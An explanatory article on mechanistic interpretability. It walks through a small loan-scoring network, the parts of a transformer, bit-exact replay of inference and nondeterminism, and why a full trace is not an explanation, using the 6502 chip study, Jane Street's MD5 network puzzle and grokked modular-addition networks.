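# Recovering a Neural Network's Computation from Its Weights and Making It Understandable

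## What do a network's weights contain, and can every step be replayed?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules, but nobody knows how to write down what all photographs of cats have in common. A neural network instead learns from examples, often millions or billions of them, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) describes. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The numbers left after many repetitions are the network's weights, which engineers also call parameters.

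Anyone who has the file of a network's weights can redo every calculation that led from an input to an output, but the file doesn't record what the numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work this out. Interest in it has spread well beyond computer science because banks, hospitals and government offices use neural networks to make decisions about people who may want to know the reasons.

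### A network small enough to work by hand

One example is a network that scores loan applications from three inputs: the applicant's income, debt and years at the current address. It has one hidden layer of two units between the inputs and the final score. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called taking the positive part, or ReLU. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single weighted sum of the inputs.

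Hidden unit 1 has a weight of 1 on income, −1 on debt and 0 on years. Hidden unit 2 has −0.5 on income, 1 on debt and 0.5 on years. The score is 2 times unit 1, minus unit 2, minus a constant of 1.5. The lender approves any application that scores zero or more. These nine numbers are all that the network has learned.

Now an applicant comes along with an income of 3, a debt of 2 and one year at the address.

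| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for unit 1 | (1 × 3) − (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | positive part of 1 | 1 |
| Sum for unit 2 | −(0.5 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | positive part of 1 | 1 |
| Score | (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) − 1.5 | −0.5 |

The score is below zero, so the lender refuses the loan. The table is a complete trace, meaning a record of all the arithmetic the network performs on one input. The values the two units take are their activations. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations depend on the application. For someone with the same income and address but a debt of 4, the sum for unit 1 is −1, so its activation is 0. Unit 2's activation rises to 3, and the score drops to −4.5.

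Because all of this is arithmetic, a person with the weights can also change a step and recompute the result. Ablation means switching off part of a network, often by setting an activation to zero, to see how the output changes. With unit 2 set to zero, the first applicant's score becomes 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the loan is approved. With unit 1 set to zero instead, the score falls to −2.5. So unit 2 changed the decision for this applicant. The applicant with a debt of 4 is still refused without unit 2, with a score of −1.5. An ablation result on one input need not hold for another, which is one reason researchers repeat the experiment on many inputs.

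### The parts of a language model

The systems behind modern chatbots are far larger but are built from the same operations. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one an ID number. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

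At each token position, the model keeps one running list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so anything one layer adds remains available to later layers until some layer cancels it out. The list holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

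The layers come in pairs, and each pair makes up a block. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a block as a plain sum:

stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token position to another. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. In "Maria lent Tom a bicycle and he", a head might bring information about "Tom" to the position of "he". The proportions depend on the text, so they are activations. The trained weights determine how the head computes the scores and what information it copies.

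The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") handles every token position separately, using the same weights each time. Its formula is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a bend such as the positive part. The loan network has exactly this form. Its h is the three facts about the applicant, W₁ holds the six hidden weights, b₁ is zero, W₂ is the pair 2 and −1, and b₂ is −1.5. A real MLP layer returns a whole list where the loan network returns one score, and Elhage and colleagues put its usual size at four hidden units for every number in the stream. In writing about language models, "neuron" normally means one of these hidden MLP units. Many current models use variants of both kinds of layer, though the overall plan is the same.

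After the last block, a final table of weights converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights of a language model consist of the token lists, the tables inside the attention and MLP layers, and the table at the end. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to ordinary software. The weights correspond to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. The architecture, the fixed plan of which table multiplies what, corresponds to the processor, and the activations correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. Like a compiled program, a file of weights contains no variable names or comments.

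### How long is the trace of a real model?

The loan network took eight multiplications, six additions and two positive parts, or roughly two operations per weight. The same rule of thumb holds for large models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the operations needed for one token as

2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (stream width)

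where N is the number of parameters outside the token lists and the context length is the number of tokens in the text. The 2 in front of N is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, an accounting that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses. The second term covers the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which involve no parameters of their own. It is minor for short texts and grows with length. In a model of standard proportions with a stream 4,000 numbers wide, the two terms become equal at around 48,000 tokens.

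The first term alone gives about 16 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. A person reading one operation per second, day and night, would need about 500 years for a single token. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In those figures, the average request has roughly 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response. Reading the operations for a request of that length would take about three million years.

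The rule applies to dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many MLP sub-networks and a small routing layer that selects a few of them for each token. V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters, a token takes about 98 billion operations rather than 3.2 trillion, which would still take a reader about 3,100 years to work through.

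### What an exact replay needs

A computer can handle a trace of this length, since a computer produced it in the first place. To reproduce it, one needs the weights exactly as the server used them, because operators often round them to fewer digits to save memory. One also needs the architecture, the tokenizer, and the full input, including earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions the operator placed before the user's message. The program usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so one also needs the sampling settings and the seed, which is the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

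Even with all that, a replay may give a different answer unless it uses the same number format, software and hardware as the original run.

Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in randomly shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

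Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, split long sums into pieces, and how they split them depends on the size of the job. A busy server processes many people's requests together in a batch. The batch size varies with traffic, and so do the order of addition and the last digits of the result. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

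Thinking Machines measured how often this happens. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with random sampling switched off so that the program always took the most probable token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version alters responses significantly. The effect is greatest in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning and affect whether the final answer is right.

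Hardware usually gives identical results when it repeats the same computation, contrary to the popular theory that results vary because thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits each time. Cankaya, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise found that whole models gave identical results once hardware type, software, number format and batch size were the same. Other people's requests affected the results only through their number, not their content. Cankaya did find unpredictable results in certain routines for weights stored as small integers, where cores add their results in whatever order they finish.

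If the variation comes from circumstances on the server, an operator can either stop those circumstances from affecting the sums or write them down.

Most engineering work has gone into the first option. Thinking Machines rewrote the basic routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for reproducible output could force every request in the same batch onto the slow routines and cut the server's output by 56 percent. It suggested that this may be why operators kept such modes mainly for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk. DeepSeek built batch-independent routines into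 its V4 models, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead when generating text as negligible. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines but controls the size of the jobs they receive, which raised throughput by 15 to 324 percent over the batch-independent approach.

Modes labelled "deterministic" are not always deterministic, though. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that besides changing the batch, a server may process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. They call a system deterministic if, with the model and its deployment settings fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state always produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position both have reached. They tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving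 programs, by this standard. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test, and in vLLM's mode none of the 90 comparisons with differently divided prompts agreed. Qin and colleagues then built their own server, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that it is deterministic. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs, and its guarantee does not hold across different types of hardware.

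Cankaya took the second route and left the standard software alone. As long as the software avoids the unpredictable integer routines, a bit-exact replay requires a record of the hardware model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from step to step, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and used it to recompute Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 blocks. In a test of one attention block on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU. This is the strongest evidence that a trace is recoverable, because the comparison covered the steps inside the model as well as the final text, and the recomputation did not need the original type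 of chip. So far, the program has covered only dense models on NVIDIA hardware.

*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that fixing the seed does not make image generators reproduce their pictures on GPUs. According to the paper, no equivalent fix was known to have been evaluated for these models.

A researcher who wants to study how an answer arose, not prove what a server did, can avoid much of the difficulty by feeding a saved copy of the answer back into the model token by token instead of generating it again. The activations may differ from the original run in their last digits, but the text stays the same.

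### Who can replay a trace

A developer can replay its own models' answers if it kept the inputs and settings. Anyone with suitable hardware can do the same when the weights are public, as they are for the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models above. Even then, the standard tools do not provide the trace by default. According to Cankaya, vLLM's public interface exposes only the probabilities of output tokens, and researchers must attach extra code to the model to see the values inside. People who use an open model through somebody else's server can run the same weights themselves, but they cannot show that their run matches the one that produced their answer unless the operator discloses the hidden instructions and the batch sizes.

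Users of a closed service such as ChatGPT or Claude cannot replay its computation, because they lack the weights, the settings and often the full input. An outside inspector could still check the company's records by recomputing a random sample. Cankaya calculates that recomputing 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one in a thousand. The operator would have to give the inspector the weights and logs or run the check under supervision, which the law may not require it to do.

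The weights alone are not enough to replay an agent's work. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by calling other software to search the web, run code, query a database, or consult notes from earlier sessions. The search engine, the database and the notes are not in the weights, and their results reach the model as text added to its input. The model's part of the work is as replayable as any other answer if that text was saved. Otherwise, repeating a search may return different pages, and the new run will reveal little about the old one. If the agent refused a loan because a credit bureau returned the wrong person's file, a perfect replay would show the model responding to that file but not how the bureau came to return it.

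### Trace, mechanism and explanation

A trace records everything the network computed on one input. The loan applicant's trace fits in a five-row table, and the trace for a chatbot's answer has trillions of operations.

A mechanism is a part of the network, or a few parts together, that does an identifiable job across many inputs. For example, unit 1 of the loan network measures how much income exceeds debt for every applicant. Barez and colleagues use the word similarly, for the organisation of activations and operations that together produce a particular behaviour. They also warn that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. A correct description of unit 1 alone would not explain why the first applicant failed, because unit 2 pulled the score below zero.

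An explanation is an account of a mechanism or a decision that a particular audience can understand and use, so different audiences need different explanations. The refused applicant might want to know that a debt of 1.8 instead of 2 would have been low enough. An auditor at the bank might care more that each extra year at the same address lowers this applicant's score by half a point, which is odd because a long stay suggests stability. Both statements follow from the network's nine numbers, but someone has to work them out because neither appears in the trace.

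## Why is a complete record of the steps not an explanation?

### A chip with nothing left to measure

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested many neuroscientists' belief that recording more of the brain would help them understand it much better. They used a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon and mapped how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. With that map, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator, but it was too slow for anyone to play them, so the behaviour they studied was each game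 starting up.

They had a complete trace and could damage any part of the chip. They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and passes numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

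In an ablation experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time into the "on" position and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Nearly half the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. The transistors that stopped only one game are not specific to that game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, which that game presumably needs during start-up and the others do not. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

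The other methods also found real patterns. A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel, much as some neurons seem "tuned" to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, another small store, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six components, some of them followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

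The analyses may have been the wrong ones, and Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any, and that damaging transistors would have taught them more if they had also controlled which instruction the chip was running. They also studied the chip only as it started up three games, which is a narrow sample. Their study shows that the standard methods failed to recover the chip's design from perfect data, but it leaves open whether better methods could.

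### A network that a solver had to recognise

In February 2025, the trading firm Jane Street set a similar puzzle. It published the complete weights of a neural network that took in a short text and returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows one solver, a university student named Alex.

Alex noticed at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Ordinary training doesn't produce that, so somebody must have built the network by hand. The last two layers were readable. They took a list of sixteen numbers and compared each one, v, with a fixed number, x, using the formula

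ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU is the positive part. If v equals x, this comes to 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one larger, it comes to 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other whole number also gives 0. The final unit adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if all sixteen numbers match. The network was checking its input against something, like a password.

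*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes a later solution of the network, which has 2,721 layers. Alex spent hours following connections through them without finding a circuit that made sense, then tried to get a computer to solve for the input. Merging units that only copied a value forward, along with similar steps, cut the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. A different kind of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and could get no further. Alex had simplified the network a hundredfold and still had no idea what it computed.

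Thinking about the people who had made the puzzle helped Alex. They must have wanted it to be solvable, but not by brute search, which suggested a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The best-known examples are hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed-length string of digits that looks random. Hash functions repeat similar steps many times, and the widths of the network's layers repeated the same pattern 32 times. Alex fed some texts into the network, computed several common hashes of the same texts with ordinary software, and found that the MD5 hashes matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

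After that, Alex could say what the parts were for. He matched groups of neurons to the variables of MD5 by searching each repeated block for the values those variables should take. He also found that the network computed the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, because an early circuit wrote the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should appear as the four numbers 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256), but the network had 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street told him the bug was unintentional. Nothing in the trace marks 384 as an error, and Alex could identify it as one only because he knew what the number was supposed to represent.

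Recognising MD5 didn't let Alex reverse it. But Jane Street had chosen a guessable target, two lowercase English words, and with a long enough word list Alex found them: "bitter lesson". The puzzle was easier than a trained network would be, because it contained a famous algorithm and was designed by people whose intentions Alex could guess at.

### What understanding adds to a trace

Knowing the algorithm helped Alex in ways that a trace does not. A short program could now replace the millions of units he had started with. He could predict the values in the second-to-last layer for a new short text without running the network, and he could describe its parts with words that programmers already knew, such as "hash" and "length".

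This treatment helps even with the nine-number loan network. When both hidden units are active, its score is 2.5 × income − 3 × debt − 0.5 × years − 1.5, and two other formulas cover all other applicants. Together, the formulas imply that the network refuses every applicant whose debt equals or exceeds their income. No trace contains that fact, because it also covers people who haven't applied yet.

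The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, proposed that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementation). Jane Street's network checks a password by computing MD5 and comparing the result, using integer weights running on an ordinary processor. A trace of its steps is close to the implementation level, so people have to learn the problem and the procedure some other way.

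Philosophers of science found the same gap in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. Under this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. This fits the case of Alex's network, which became far less opaque to him over time although its weights stayed the same. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the observer's limits. If so, more skill or time would not remove it.

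In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that slowing a computation down would not make it transparent. Humphreys had suggested earlier that it would, if a person could then examine each step. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, as it would for the computation behind a single token from a chatbot, and anyone who finished would still have to work out how the steps combined to produce the result.

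In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two standards that a transparent model might meet. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan network is easily simulatable but only partly decomposable, because its first unit has a plain meaning but its second computes a mixture of debt, years and income that nobody has a word for. Nobody could work through the MD5 network by hand, but its parts make sense to someone who knows the algorithm. Creel adds that working through one input reveals little about the whole model, since a complicated program may have one very simple path, such as one that immediately prints an error message.

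Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A bit-exact replay of a neural network provides a great deal of run transparency, which can be what an investigator needs. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, the algorithm and the code are both fine, and only facts about that run will reveal the fault. But Creel points out that a person could trace every neuron's response to a photograph, correctly predict the classification, and still lack functional transparency, because they wouldn't know why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed.

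### Rules that are too complex, and rules that make no sense

People can be dissatisfied with a description even when it is short and accurate. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that lawyers and computer scientists have confused two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and entangled for people to follow. This is more likely when the model has many inputs, when a small change in an input can make the output jump, or when raising an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't see why those rules should hold. They borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

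The loan network is about as easy to inspect as a neural network can be. It has three inputs and no sudden jumps, and each input pushes the score in only one direction. Yet extra years at the same address lower the score, and most people would expect the opposite. Selbst and Barocas would call this rule counterintuitive because it contradicts what people expect. They use "nonintuitive" for cases like the fruit and the shoes, where people have no expectation. In either case, the loan applicant wants a reason for the rule.

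The weights can't show why the lender's model counts staying put against an applicant. In the lender's old records, people who had stayed put for years may really have repaid less often, or somebody may have entered that column with the wrong sign. Either could produce the same nine numbers. This is why Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They also warn against throwing out every rule that seems strange, because finding patterns that people would miss is much of the point of machine learning. They argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't help much either, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

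*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a different distinction. It uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means to someone with a particular purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a rejected rental application, an explanation might be that the applicant's details, put into the model's equation, give a result below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant has no rental history and needs to build one.

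Broniatowski uses "explanation" more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word covers both, but the distinction is useful. An engineer fixing the model needs to know the mechanism, while the applicant mostly doesn't. Still, advice to build a rental history is good only if the missing history caused the rejection, and finding that out requires looking at the mechanism.

### Does a trained network have a short description?

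All this assumes that a shorter, clearer account exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt it, at least for networks that do difficult things. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Some tasks do have short solutions. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, although people have long tried to distil good play into books. Any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that a strong player uses.

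Lillicrap and Kording's reason is that the world is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison with physics, where temperature and pressure summarize the motion of countless atoms. These summaries work because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that the parts of a trained network that people can understand are its architecture, objective and learning rule. The rest comes from the data, which nobody can usefully communicate.

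When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, the evidence that such networks can't be compressed into a readable form was suggestive. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had mostly stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no more readable. But these failures don't prove that compression is impossible, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that people may one day understand such a network. Researchers have already found simpler descriptions of some networks. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, describe an artificial network of 5,000 units whose activity always stayed within six dimensions. The research institute IAIFI describes a method called MIPS that trains small networks, simplifies them and rewrites the algorithms they learned as readable Python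 code. These examples don't refute Lillicrap and Kording, who accept that simple tasks have short solutions, but they do show that training doesn't always produce an unreadable network.

The weaker step in the argument is from "long" to "impossible to understand". Nobody remembers a whole encyclopedia or could shorten it to a page without losing most of it, but a reader with a question about balloons can look up one entry. Similarly, explaining one decision might take only a small part of what a network has learned. But that knowledge isn't organized under headings, and many features can share the same neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. Only experiments can settle whether researchers can separate these features.

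The recipe is also a poor answer for anyone affected by a decision. "We trained it on past loans to make as few errors as possible" applies equally to every approval and every refusal. More ambitious theories of training would have the same limitation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that nothing about training is hidden and that complexity is the obstacle. They are much more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording about finding simple laws, but those laws would mostly describe overall statistics, such as how a network's performance improves with size. They compare this theory to physics and expect mechanistic interpretability to play the role of biology.

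### Nobody reads ordinary software line by line either

One might object that this standard is unfair to neural networks. Few people have read the code of their operating system, and no one could keep all of it in mind, but people don't consider it a mystery.

Ordinary software differs because people wrote it in named parts. A programmer can call a function to multiply two matrices without reading its code. As Creel describes, such a function performs one specific task and guarantees a certain type of output if it receives the right input. People can therefore understand a program one piece at a time and test each piece against its purpose. Jonas and Kording call the 6502 well understood for the same reason. Engineers know each module's name, which area of the chip it covers, and how its outputs depend on its inputs.

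People can design a program and still not know everything it does. The name of a part describes what someone meant it to do, and the part may do something else. Creel discusses climate models, which grow over many years and fill up with "kludges", local patches that make the program work for no principled reason. Enough kludges can change the algorithm that the model carries out. In cosmology, scientists found previously unknown coding errors by running the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Jane Street built every part of its network deliberately and still didn't know about the bug in the length circuit.

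The reply is right that reading every line is the wrong test, for networks as much as for software. But a programmer starts with names and checks whether the code matches them. A researcher studying a trained network must also come up with the names, for parts that may not have clear boundaries. The Donkey Kong transistors show that a name can fit an experiment perfectly and still be wrong.

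## Can the learned procedure be read from the weights themselves?

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have identified the parts of at least one small network produced by ordinary training and found sensible names for them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17.

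The network has a single block with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a late jump that researchers call grokking. It couldn't have memorised pairs that weren't in its training data, so its weights had to contain some general method.

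Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the table of token lists, which holds one list for each number from 0 to 112. They analyzed this table with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the rest of the network mainly used five of those six. Waves suit modular addition because both repeat.

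For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The token lists turn the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn. After 113 steps the point is back where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

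sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. Finally, the network compares that point with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, so the network can store them as weights. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

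With only one frequency, some wrong answers would come very close. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. If all five counted equally, the scores of the right answer to 100 + 30 and of one wrong answer would be:

| Frequency k | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 25 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
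| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

If this account is right, the table that converts the MLP neurons' activations into logits needs only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that everything else in the table amounted to less than 0.55 percent of its size. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. They also tested the account by ablating frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, which suggests that they were mostly noise.

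Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed during training, which the network's accuracy did not reveal. They measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own at each stage and found that the general method had formed gradually, well before the sudden jump in accuracy. The jump came as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

### A dispute about the middle step

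Similar networks may add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-block transformer with one whose attention proportions were fixed, both trained on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the standard model used the procedure above, which they called the Clock. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a value from a by a value from b, which adjustable attention can do, whereas fixed attention can only add the two points.

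Zhong and colleagues proposed that the fixed-attention model used another procedure, which they called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The direction of the midpoint from the centre of the circle depends on a + b, so it reveals which "slice" the answer is in. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b, which gives each candidate answer a score of

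|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the network's prediction less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency in the fixed-attention model, the formula with this factor explained about 99 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

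Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. They downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In both models, the sums going into those neurons formed a flat disc, as the Pizza account predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that both models carry out the same, more abstract procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

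Everyone in this dispute accepts the circles and the small set of frequencies. They disagree about how the network combines the two inputs and how different two procedures must be to count as distinct. The dispute has lasted for years, even though the network is tiny and anyone can study its weights.

Finding a procedure also depends on describing the weights in suitable terms. When researchers trained transformers on modular multiplication, they saw a mixture of all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a network in terms of exponents instead. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication becomes modular addition of exponents, but a researcher has to think of using exponents first.

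### Why larger models are harder to read

The addition network does a single task that mathematicians already understood. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain many more circuits for much harder tasks. There is no known formula for continuing an English sentence that could serve the purpose the trigonometric identities served for addition. The neurons of a language model are also often polysemantic, meaning each responds to several things that look unrelated to people.

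One response is to look for connections between parts that are easier to name, such as words. When a language model reads the token "IN", it adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. To compute the logit for "E", it multiplies the stream by another list, number by number, and adds up the products. Multiplying the two lists in the same way gives a single number, called a virtual weight, for the direct effect of "IN" on "E". The weights file doesn't contain this number, but it can be calculated from the file and is the same for every text.

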